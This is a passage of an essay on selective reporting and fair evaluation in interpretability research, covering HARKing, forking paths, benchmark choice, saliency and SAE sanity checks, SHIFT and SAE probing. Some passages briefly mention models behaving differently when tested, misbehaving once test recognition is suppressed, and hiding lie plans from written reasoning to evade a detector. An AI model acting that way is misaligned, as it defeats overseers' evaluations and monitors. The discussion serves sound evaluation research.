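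Kerr suspected that HARKing does more harm than good, but he conceded that the question was open. Rubin (2022), in a paper also called *The Costs of HARKing*, reviewed the twelve potential harms on Kerr's list and argued that they are misconceived or lack evidence. A researcher's choice of which numbers to put in a results table can depend on how they came out, and readers need to know if it did, even though the numbers themselves are the same whenever somebody thought of the hypothesis.

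### Choices that don't feel like choices

While HARKing concerns the hypothesis, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, focused on the many small decisions between a hypothesis and a published number, which they called researcher degrees of freedom. To show how much these decisions can affect a result, they had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track that came with Windows 7. According to their birth dates, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, with p = 0.040. (A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if there is no real effect, and by convention a result below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.) The students were real and the statistics were legitimate, but Simmons and his co-authors had left themselves room to make choices during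 the study and didn't mention this when they first presented the result.

They also simulated thousands of experiments on random numbers, so that any significant result was a false positive, and counted how often a researcher with some freedom would find one. The middle column below gives a loose equivalent for someone testing a probe. The percentages apply only to the simulated experiments.

| Freedom the simulated researcher had | Loose equivalent in a test of probes | False positives at the 5% level |
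|---|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, or their average | Reporting AUC, the miss rate, or a mix of both | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 observations per group if the first 20 show nothing | Collecting more test prompts after a disappointing result | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender in different ways, or not at all | Adjusting for prompt length, or not | 11.7% |
| Three conditions, with any two or all three reported | Dropping one of three datasets | 12.6% |
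| All of these together | | 60.7% |

Checking the results more often raises the chance of finding a false effect. A simulated researcher who started with 10 observations per group, tested again after each new one, and stopped at 50 found a false effect 22% of the time.

Simmons and colleagues attribute selective analysis to researchers' desire for a significant result and real uncertainty about the right way to analyse data, not to malice. They found that psychologists discarding reaction times that were "too slow" used cutoffs from one second to five. Each cutoff was defensible, so a researcher could pick whichever one helped and sincerely believe in it.

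*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that the problem arises even when a researcher runs only one analysis. It writes a statistical test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices about what to include and compare. If the researcher fixes φ before seeing the data, the p-value is valid. If she computes the test for many versions of φ and reports the best, she is fishing. Gelman and Loken think it is more common for a researcher to run a single test, but one she would have changed if the data had come out differently. They write this case as T(y; φ(y)).

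Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when its questions are about health care or about the military. If the expected pattern appeared only among men, it would fit the theory because men might be more ideological, and if it appeared only among women, it would also fit because women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher tests whichever pattern she sees and truthfully reports one p-value.

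Our researcher could do the same with her latents. She sees from the average scores that latents look good on threats, and reasons that threats involve one clean concept, which a sparse method should handle well. So she runs a significance test on threats. If the latents had looked good on cyberattacks instead, she would have thought of the distinctive vocabulary of hacking and run her test there. In either case, she wouldn't feel that she was choosing a task to suit her results.

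In a letter included in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Michael Wiebe asked how this differs from ordinary multiple testing, in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the significant ones. The error rate can be the same. If our researcher measures every task equally precisely, looks at twenty differences, and tests only the largest, she will get a false win exactly as often as if she had tested all twenty. But she can now truthfully say that she ran only one test. Gelman and Loken regret having used the word "fishing" because researchers who know they didn't fish may conclude that they have nothing to worry about.

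Researchers often reply that they would have done the same analysis whatever the data looked like. Gelman and Loken find this implausible, partly because researchers who study nearly the same question make different choices. Two papers in the same psychology journal in 2013 looked for effects of fertility on women, one on the colour of their clothes and the other on their politics. The clothing team compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, and said this was standard practice in their field. The politics team compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. Both teams found significant effects. Gelman and Loken also ask why a team that had settled its analysis in advance would not preregister it, which means putting the plan on public record first.

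### The benchmark lottery

Machine-learning researchers usually compare methods on benchmarks, which are shared collections of tasks with fixed data and scoring. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argue that the choice of tasks strongly influences which method looks best. They re-ranked about 55 language models using only some of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 sets disagreed about the top three. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, the model with the best overall score came first on none of the five individual tasks they list.

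Researchers who use an established benchmark don't choose their own tasks, but the benchmark's designers had to choose which ones to include. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require a model to relate two or more pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues think that this favours Transformers, the design behind most language models, and that equally sensible tasks might have encouraged other designs.

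Where there is no accepted benchmark, researchers can end up finding experimental setups that suit their models, perhaps without knowing it. Dehghani and colleagues call this rigging the lottery. Their example is recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. Papers in that field split the same datasets differently and use different measures of success, and in one case the same methods ranked differently when the measure changed. Some researchers in such fields also leave out failed experiments, often to avoid bad reviews.

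Sharkey and colleagues list some interpretability benchmarks for individual steps, such as breaking a network into components, but researchers with a new probe don't have to test it on a standard set of tasks. In this respect, interpretability is closer to recommender systems than to language understanding.

Dehghani and colleagues also discuss a more familiar worry, that a field will overfit to its benchmarks because thousands of researchers test their models on the same examples. Some researchers built new test sets for popular datasets, others analysed Kaggle competitions, and both found less overfitting than theory had suggested. So a score can fairly measure how well a method does one task but still predict poorly how well it will do another.

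A method's results can differ between tasks because of measurement noise or because the method works better on some tasks than on others. A researcher who reports only her best task will mislead readers in a different way in each case.

### When the method is never better

Suppose that the SAE probe is exactly as good as the baseline on all twenty tasks. The measured difference on each task still varies by chance, because the test set is finite and training involves some randomness. Assume that these errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The researcher declares a win when the SAE probe leads by more than 3.3 points, which happens by chance on 5% of tasks. The probability that she gets at least one win is

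1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

so she is more likely than not to have something to publish. (If she used the usual two-sided test, which also looks for significant losses, a win would take 3.9 points and the probability would be 40%.)

The win will also look fairly large. The highest of twenty independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.87, so noise alone gives her best task an average gain of 1.87 × 2 ≈ 3.7 points.

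If she collects new threats and new harmless requests and runs the comparison again, the expected difference is zero, however many tasks she tried before. But the new comparison has to resample whatever caused the original error. Dehghani and colleagues point out that a model's score depends partly on uncontrolled variation in training. If the SAE probe won because of a lucky training run, the same trained probe would keep that advantage on new prompts, so she should retrain both probes as well.

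### When the method is better at some tasks

It's more realistic to assume that the SAE probe is better at some tasks and worse at others. The 2026 paper *Agent Evaluation Reliability* gives some evidence from a neighbouring area. It fits a statistical model to the results of AI agents on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, and estimates how far an AI model's performance on a particular task departs from what its general ability and the task's difficulty would predict. The standard deviation of these departures was 0.88 on the paper's scale (interval 0.75 to 1.01), compared with 2.41 for differences in difficulty between tasks. Probes aren't agents, but it would be surprising if they were equally good at every task.

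Suppose the SAE probe's true advantage varies between tasks, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 points, and the measurement error is the same as before. The measured differences then reflect both true variation and measurement error, so their standard deviation is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 points. The largest measured gain among twenty tasks therefore averages 1.87 × 2.83 ≈ 5.3 points.

To find how much of this is real, multiply the measured gain by the share of the variance that comes from true differences:

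5.3 × 2² / (2² + 2²) ≈ 2.6 points

If the researcher or another team compares the two probes on threats using fresh data, they can expect the SAE probe to have an advantage of about 2.6 points. The advantage on threats is real, but the SAE probe's average advantage over all tasks is still zero, because its losses on some tasks cancel its gains on others.

The table shows how both results depend on the number of tasks she tries.

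| Tasks tried | Chance of a false win if there are no real differences | Average gain on the best task if there are no real differences | Average gain on the best task if true advantages vary | Part of that gain that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2.3 points | 3.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 64% | 3.7 points | 5.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 99% | 5.0 points | 7.1 points | 3.5 points |

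Testing on fresh data therefore catches false wins, but it doesn't stop readers from thinking a real win applies more broadly than it does. Her paper is correct if it is called "SAE probes detect threats better than linear probes", but wrong if it uses threats as an example to argue that SAE probes are better monitors. In the second case, a successful replication will make readers more confident in the mistake, which they could discover only by seeing the other nineteen results.

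Real experiments won't match these figures exactly. Tasks that share prompts or use the same SAE tend to have correlated errors, so twenty of them provide fewer than twenty independent chances of a lucky result. The misleading gain also depends on how much the method's true advantage varies between tasks, which nobody knows before running it on many of them.

Sharkey and colleagues write that the most demanding test of an interpretability tool is a fair comparison with relevant baselines on real-world tasks that nobody has cherry-picked. They describe such evaluations as still "relatively uncommon", which is their expert judgement rather than a count. They warn that the field may favour methods that do well only in the best case and on simple tasks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a later review, raises a similar concern about "cherry-picked" achievements and methods that lack broader evaluation.

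Sharkey and colleagues describe an example they call streetlight interpretability. Researchers who study circuits (the parts of a network that together carry out some task) have deliberately chosen tasks that are simple to define and study. Their explanations of those tasks may be good. But the successes give a misleading impression of how hard it would be to explain an arbitrary task, and new data for the same simple tasks wouldn't correct it. Attempts to explain arbitrary tasks have gone less well.

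### Correcting for the number of attempts

A researcher who runs many tests can limit false wins with the Bonferroni correction, the simplest standard remedy, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With twenty tasks, each has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, so a win requires a lead of 5.6 points instead of 3.3. The chance of any false win across all twenty is then at most 5%, even if the errors are correlated.

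The correction also makes her miss more real effects. If the SAE probe really had a 4-point advantage on threats, she would detect it 64% of the time without the correction and only 21% of the time with it. Retesting her best task on fresh data avoids much of this loss because she then runs only one test, but she has to collect the extra data.

The correction also doesn't address scope. In the example where true advantages vary, there is still a 38% chance that at least one of the twenty tasks will show a lead above 5.6 points. Most of those wins would reflect a real advantage on that task, but the average advantage across tasks would still be zero.

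A more practical difficulty is that the correction requires the number of attempts, which readers seldom know. Suppose a paper reports a single win with p = 0.01. The paper could look exactly the same whether the researchers made one attempt or reported the best of many. Chance would produce such a result 1% of the time with one attempt, 18% of the time with 20 independent attempts, and 63% of the time with 100.

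The researchers may not know how many tasks they tried either. It isn't clear whether to count a pilot run on ten prompts, or a task they dropped because the labels looked bad, when they checked the labels only because the result was disappointing. Other teams may have tried the same idea and published nothing. Sharkey and colleagues note that papers on circuits usually present only the final explanation and leave out the rounds of guessing and testing that led to it. With forking paths, there is no record of the other tests, because the researcher would have run them only if the data had been different.

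A Bonferroni correction for every experiment she could have run would be far too strict, because many of those experiments would share most of their data and give nearly the same answer. Three options for each of five choices gave 243 possible experiments, and correcting for all of them would require a lead of about 7.1 points.

Simmons and colleagues instead propose that researchers disclose every variable they collected and every condition they ran, including the failures, and report how the result changes if excluded data are put back. They recommend the word "only", as in "participants reported only their age and gender", because it commits the writer to a complete list. An interpretability paper could say, "We compared the probes on only these twenty tasks." That would give readers the count they need for a correction and, if the paper includes the scores, most of what they need to judge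 scope. Simmons and colleagues admit that their rules won't stop someone who is willing to lie.

### Whether an outsider can detect the selection

If researchers don't disclose what they left out, perhaps an auditor could find it. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in another part of AI research. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a model to reach another decision. In their fictional example, Bob's model rejects Alice's loan application. Bob tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob had said that he preferred explanations that change as few features as possible, so he should have given her the gender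 explanation, which changes only one.

Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if the provider's ranking rule puts another available explanation above it. They then tried to detect cherry-picking using real data. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the standard Adult dataset and used a program called DiCE to generate ten explanations for each person from ten random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). Their simulated Bob avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. Alice, now his auditor, had his code, his model, his seeds and the rule he claimed to follow.

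Alice caught Bob when he claimed to choose the explanation closest to the person's actual data, because some of his choices were further away than others in the set. When he claimed instead to choose the one that changed the fewest features, she checked ten people and found nothing wrong. Many explanations change the same number of features, so Bob could usually find one that tied for the fewest and did not change sex or marital status. Eight of the first 100 cases would have exposed him. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten random cases has a 43% chance of finding nothing, and it takes about 36 checks to have a 95% chance of catching him.

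Detection was harder when the auditor didn't know the seeds. Hinns and colleagues ran the program 200 times, varying the seeds of the model and of DiCE, and averaged the results over the same 500 people. DiCE could change any feature in half of the runs and only non-sensitive features in the other half. They then paired the runs by seed. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, which means that hiding the sensitive explanations improved Bob's score. DiCE stops at the first explanation that works, so its results depend heavily on chance, and the variation between seeds was often larger than the effect of the cherry-picking.

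Hinns and colleagues consider detection infeasible in almost any realistic case if the auditor sees only the explanations. One exception is when the set of explanations is too complicated for the kind of model the provider claims to use.

Alice needs only one better explanation to show that Bob cherry-picked, but to clear him she would have to check every explanation he could have produced. Bob can also look at the explanations first and then announce a reasonable rule that favours the one he likes. If Alice reruns his code and gets the same output, she confirms that his procedure can produce that explanation, but she still doesn't know what else he ran. Hinns and colleagues therefore have little confidence in detection, and recommend that providers commit to their seeds in advance and that each industry agree on standard procedures.

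The problem with reproduction carries over to interpretability research, though the numbers don't, because Bob was deliberately hiding something and was choosing between explanations of single decisions. If a researcher releases the code for her comparison on threats, anyone can confirm that the latents did better, but nobody can tell from the code that she left out nineteen other tasks, whether she dropped them cynically or just found them less interesting. Unlike Alice, her readers can measure the scope of the result themselves by running the released probes on other kinds of harmful request, chosen without regard to how well latents do on them.

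## What makes a task a real test of a method

Even if our researcher reports all twenty of her comparisons, readers will learn little from them if almost any probe could do well. A task tests a method only if the method could fail it and would be unlikely to succeed if the claimed insight were false. Researchers can easily violate the second condition without noticing.

One way to express it is as a ratio:

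P(success | the insight is real) / P(success | the insight is an illusion)

Suppose a method based on a real insight would succeed at some task 90% of the time, and a method based on an illusion 80% of the time. Success is then about 1.1 times as likely for a method based on a real insight, so a reader who started at even odds should be only 53% confident that the insight is real after seeing the method succeed. On a harder task, where the chances are 60% and 5%, success is 12 times as likely, and the same reader should end up 92% confident.

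Failures need the same scrutiny, because a method can fail at a task that even a real insight wouldn't have helped with. Marks makes this complaint about the experiments that tested SAE probes on unfamiliar data. He thinks that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce probes that generalise much better, because the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. A Google DeepMind researcher replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that losing to linear probes by a wide margin implied that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. Both can be right, because the failures are good evidence against using SAEs for this task but weaker evidence that SAEs describe the model badly.

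### Saliency maps on untrained networks

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. Many saliency methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so a model with different weights gets a different explanation. The maps often looked convincing. A typical one highlighted a bird's outline, eye and beak.

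*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. It compared maps from a trained network with maps from the same network after randomizing the weights, either throughout the network or in a single layer. It also compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were among the methods found not to depend on the model or its training data, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

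A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds. If its map looks as good as the trained network's, the method is probably just finding edges in the photograph, which doesn't require a neural network. People had judged the maps by whether they looked right, and a method could pass that test without revealing anything about the network.

The randomization tests also have a weakness, because whether a method passes depends on the images and the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. This made it clear which object a good map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right one, and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed. The original finding still stands, since one convincing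 map from an untrained network is enough to show that convincing maps prove little. But a method that fails on ordinary photographs may still be useful elsewhere.

### Sparse autoencoders against random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to SAEs. They began with artificial activations so that they would know the right answer. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model.

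They measured reconstruction by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

When some directions were much more common than others, as they are in practice, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. The gap was even larger when every direction was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about two thirds of the variance.

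For a real model nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with ones whose training they restricted. In one version they froze the decoder (the second layer, which stores each latent's direction) at its random starting values, and in another they froze the encoder (the first layer). In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder could learn but had to stay near its random start. If the usual metrics detect real learning, the normal SAEs should score much higher.

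The table gives results for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Small differences between the figures mean little because the figures come from more than one SAE design and sparsity level.

| Metric | Normal SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Fully frozen decoder or encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Readability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 | With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents score above 0.7 |
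| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.63 |

Researchers score readability with two language models. One describes a latent from examples of text that activate it, and the other uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. In the editing test, researchers change latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, then check whether it still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

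The soft-frozen results look worse for SAEs than they are, because a soft-frozen SAE learns more than the label "random baseline" suggests. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees. In the 2,304-dimensional activation space, two random directions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular. A soft-frozen latent can therefore move much closer to a useful direction than a random one would be, and its encoder has no such constraint.

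The fully frozen versions are a cleaner comparison, and they did much worse than normal SAEs at reconstruction and editing, so those two metrics do reflect some learning. Detecting a concept from one latent barely reflects any, since at one sparsity level the version with a frozen decoder tied with the normal SAE at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size explains this. With 73,728 latents, a few will match almost any concept by luck, and the test picks the latent that best separates the labelled examples. This is the same problem as picking the best of twenty tasks, except that the selection happens inside the metric.

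Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend comparing new designs with the frozen versions as a minimum check.

### Whether internal metrics predict usefulness

Explained variance and readability are internal metrics, defined in the technique's own terms. A downstream task has a goal you could state without mentioning interpretability. "Make this model more honest" qualifies, but "find the circuit for this behaviour" doesn't, because by definition only an interpretability technique could achieve it.

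Internal metrics are easy to compute, and researchers could reasonably rely on them if they predicted downstream results. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels. They scored each SAE's readability much as Korznikov and colleagues did, then used its latents to steer the model towards particular concepts. A language model graded the outputs from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

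They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of SAEs, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. They got 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more readable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent or slightly negative among the least sparse, but these figures are rough because there were only 15 SAEs at each sparsity level.

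Most latents steer badly, so Wang and colleagues kept only those with the largest effect on the model's confidence in its next token. The selection roughly doubled the steering scores, although the best average was still only 0.40 out of 2. It also reduced τ to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is "at best irrelevant" for the most effective steering latents. I'd draw a weaker conclusion, because the readability score still covered the whole SAE while the steering score now covered only a few selected latents. They also tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the best, which probably added noise. The experiment shows that a team choosing an SAE for steering would learn little from its average readability, but it doesn't show whether a readable latent steers better than an unreadable one. They make no claim about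 uses other than steering.

### Three grades of demonstration

Marks wants researchers to use downstream tasks to guard against insights that are illusory or that are true but don't matter. He distinguishes three grades of demonstration.

A fair fight compares the interpretability method with other methods that have access to the same resources. If a technique for making a model more honest uses the model's internals and a set of examples of honesty, the alternatives may use them too. These alternatives might include telling the model to be honest, showing it the examples in a prompt, and fine-tuning it on them. A no-holds-barred contest also allows the alternatives to use anything else that would help, such as new data. An "in the wild" demonstration applies the method to a problem that arises naturally, outside an experiment designed to show off the method.

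Marks asks researchers only for a fair fight, and he accepts toy tasks. He thinks a fair fight provides most of the evidence that an insight is real, and that arguments about which problems future AI will pose can partly replace the other two grades. A small team can therefore meet his standard.

It also lets the researchers decide which resources everyone has, and each resource they rule out may eliminate a rival method. Forbidding extra labels, for example, weakens fine-tuning. If they also forbid synthetic data and any change to the training text, their own technique may be the only one that can compete. The comparison would still meet the definition of a fair fight, because the restrictions apply equally to everyone.

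### SHIFT and the deleted words

Marks's own best-known demonstration shows how this can go wrong. In 2024, he and his colleagues published SHIFT, a method they applied to the biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations, used an SAE to find the latents it relied on, and had a person judge which were about gender. They then switched off the gender latents and retrained the classifier's final layer.

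The usual methods for removing an unwanted cue need examples in which the cue doesn't match the correct answer, and the task's rules excluded such examples. Marks could think of only one reasonable rival, a concept bottleneck, which forces a classifier to decide using concepts that people have named in advance. Without those rules, someone could have generated a few biographies of male nurses, and Marks says SHIFT would "most certainly not" have beaten that approach.

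Tim Hua later deleted the gendered words from the biographies and trained an ordinary classifier on what was left. It did about as well as SHIFT. Word deletion needs no resource that SHIFT didn't have, so the comparison was fair, and SHIFT showed no clear advantage. The rules had always allowed word deletion, but the original team hadn't thought of it.

Marks accepts the criticism and separates two claims that the experiment could have supported. The first is that SHIFT works as intended. It could have failed, for instance if switching off the latents had left enough information about gender for the classifier to relearn the shortcut, but it didn't fail in that way. The second is that SHIFT beats simpler methods, which Hua's result refutes for this task.

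SHIFT would have succeeded on the biographies even if it were only an elaborate form of word deletion, so its success there can't rule that out. A defender could argue that word deletion is a hack that would fail on subtler cues, and that there is no reason to expect the same of SHIFT. Marks isn't so sure. Switching off those latents may have worked only because it amounts to deleting the words, in which case SHIFT would fail on subtler cues too. A better test would use a cue that no list of words captures.

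Marks still defends the restriction on data, because he thinks some real problems share it. One way to check such a defence is to ask whether someone indifferent to the technique would face the same restriction. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* gives an example that passes this check. A hospital wants a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest x-rays, but all the scans with pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, so the classifier learns to recognise the hospital. Better data might require moving sick patients between hospitals, so even a radiologist who had never heard of SAEs would face the same restriction.

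The biography task fails the check, but a task like it can still be a useful stand-in for one that passes. Google DeepMind gives the example of researchers preparing for AI whose outputs are too advanced for people to judge. They could show a current model's outputs only to a weaker model and not read them themselves. This restriction is artificial today, but anyone supervising the more advanced AI would really face it. The researchers then have to argue that the future problem will have this restriction and no easy way around it. They also can't use the check to find out whether they have overlooked a rival method, just as Marks could not have foreseen word deletion from the rules of the biography task.

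When an overlooked rival method turns up, Marks concludes that the task was easier than he had thought, so success on it was weaker evidence for SAEs. He also concludes that problems that need interpretability are rarer than he had thought, which counts against the field as a whole. The weight each conclusion deserves depends on the rival. If it is itself an interpretability method, most of the credit moves from SAEs to that method.

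### Proxy tasks and Goodhart's law

A toy task can show that an insight is real without showing that it matters. A Google DeepMind team therefore ties each task to the larger goal that the project serves, which it calls a North Star. Researchers usually can't study this goal directly because it concerns future models, so they track progress towards it with a proxy task that they can attempt on today's models. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would make them believe they had made progress on the North Star. They no longer consider lower reconstruction error a good proxy because they see no clear goal that it serves.

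In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the larger goal was to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy was to suppress one current model's recognition of tests. Even this proxy could mislead, because the vector the researchers subtracted might have been entangled with concepts related to misbehaviour. Subtracting it would then have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check.

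A proxy also becomes less reliable as people optimise for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind's example is a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". If 95 of the 100 lies in a benchmark come with such an admission, the detector can catch 95% of them. But the detector is meant to catch lies told by a model that has learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, and it would catch none of those.

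The Sonnet 4.5 work could have gone wrong in the same way. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found that many vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but not all of them made it misbehave more. If the team had chosen the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, the measured rate would have reflected that choice as well as the model's behaviour. In its account of the work, Google DeepMind recommends optimising only how well the vector suppresses recognition of tests, and then measuring the rate of misbehaviour without optimising it. Researchers can apply this advice to most proxies by deciding beforehand which metric they will optimise and which they will only measure.

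*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises judging interpretability by whether a chosen downstream metric moves. The criticism has some merit, because a team could raise a detection score by trying vectors at random and learn nothing about the model, or it could correctly explain a mechanism that no current metric depends on. But a proxy task can itself be about understanding. Google DeepMind accepts as a proxy task any falsifiable prediction that follows from an explanation, provided that understanding the phenomenon serves the larger goal. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, then removing that direction should make the model answer harmful ones, a prediction that could easily have failed. Google DeepMind also wants researchers to avoid stating the prediction purely in interpretability terms, since "this latent is causally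 meaningful" is harder to disprove than "this vector increases blackmail".

### Actionable interpretability

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, calls for better evaluation criteria. It defines interpretability work as actionable if its insights guide decisions outside the field that people would not otherwise have made.

They rate work on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a vague remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A paper that proposes an exact but untested change to how developers train models is concrete but unvalidated. In one study that scores highly on both, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to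 grandmasters.

Orgad and colleagues propose standards for validation that address several of the problems above. They object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve", and want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning as well. They ask whether a finding carries over to other models, and whether an intervention changes its target without damaging unrelated abilities. They also want experiments with human users for explanations meant to help people, because earlier studies found that explanations don't reliably improve people's decisions. Many researchers don't yet meet these standards. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

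The proposal works better as a checklist than as a measurement, because Orgad and colleagues give no scale for either dimension and readers will rarely know what somebody would have decided without the insight. Concrete advice can also be wrong. A saliency map might show only the edges in an x-ray, yet a doctor could still act on the concrete advice to look at the highlighted region. Only validation could expose the mistake, and it would have to include a comparison with an untrained network or with a doctor who had no map.

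David Bau defends curiosity-driven work, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that such work is necessary and don't ask every paper to be actionable at once, but they want researchers to name the problem they eventually hope to solve and, where possible, to carry out the proposed action themselves. Our researcher could do all of this for threats of violence by specifying a monitor, running it on realistic traffic and beating a fine-tuned classifier. Her paper would then score highly on both dimensions even if she had chosen threats because they gave the best of her twenty results.

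## Strong baselines and broad task sets

Suppose our researcher reports that her SAE probe detects threats with an AUC of 0.95. The SAE seems to have helped if logistic regression on raw activations gets 0.90 on the same requests, but if an attention probe gets 0.97, the result gives no reason to use the SAE. The conclusion depends on the baseline even when the requests, labels and metric stay the same, so choosing the baseline is part of choosing the task.

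Her reported gain has two parts:

SAE probe − chosen rival = (SAE probe − best rival) + (best rival − chosen rival)

The last bracket is the gap between the best baseline she could have used and the one she chose. It can't be negative, and it doesn't depend on the SAE. If the gap is 2 points on every task, an SAE probe that only matches the best baseline will appear to win every task by 2 points. A weak baseline therefore makes any task more favourable to the SAE probe, and adding tasks doesn't correct this. With the standard deviation of 2 points per task assumed earlier, the average over 100 independent tasks would have a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the spurious gain would look conclusive.

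Testing a method on many tasks guards against picking the one where it happens to do well, but researchers also need a strong baseline to find out whether it does worse than existing alternatives. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to provide both for SAE probes in early 2025. Smith and colleagues, working in parallel, studied a single task in more depth.

### A hundred and thirteen datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing because people already use it and SAEs could plausibly help. They expected ordinary probes to do better when there was plenty of clean data, since an SAE loses some of the information in the activations. They hoped SAE probes would do better when data were scarce or bad, because those probes rely on a few clean concepts.

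The SAE probing team gathered 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The questions include whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether one statement follows from another. The team wanted a wide and difficult range so that it wouldn't look only where it was easy to look, according to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*. The researchers had originally collected the datasets for other purposes, so they are less likely to have picked them to make SAEs look good or bad. They discarded some datasets but kept the original numbering, which runs up to 163.

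The collection is less varied than its size suggests. Twenty-one of the datasets concern stock phrases, such as "living room" or "credit card", and any given method probably performs similarly on all of them.

The main experiments used Google's Gemma 2 9B and the ready-made Gemma Scope SAEs. As baselines, the team trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations
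- nearest neighbours, which labels an example according to the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Each could use any of ten settings. The SAE probes were all logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents, taken from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents.

### The quiver of arrows

With so many methods on each side, a careless comparison would let each side submit its best test score. The side with more entries would then have more chances to be lucky. Kantamneni and colleagues instead asked what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available, and called their design the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, it works like this:

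1. Train all the baselines and choose the one with the highest AUC on the validation data.
2. Record that method's AUC on the test data.
3. Add the SAE probes to the collection, choose again by validation AUC, and record the new choice's test AUC.
4. Subtract the test AUC in step 2 from the one in step 3.

Suppose logistic regression is the best baseline, scoring 0.93 on validation and 0.92 on test, and an SAE probe scores 0.94 on validation but 0.90 on test. A practitioner choosing by validation score would pick the SAE probe and end up 0.02 worse off on test. If the SAE probe had scored below 0.93 on validation, the practitioner would have kept logistic regression and gained nothing from the SAE probe. An SAE probe therefore improves the practitioner's test score only if it beats the best baseline on both validation and test.

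At one stage, SAE probes seemed to beat the baselines on some very noisy datasets because the researchers were comparing the highest test score from each side. When they selected by validation score instead, they couldn't reliably tell which method would do better, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably due to chance.

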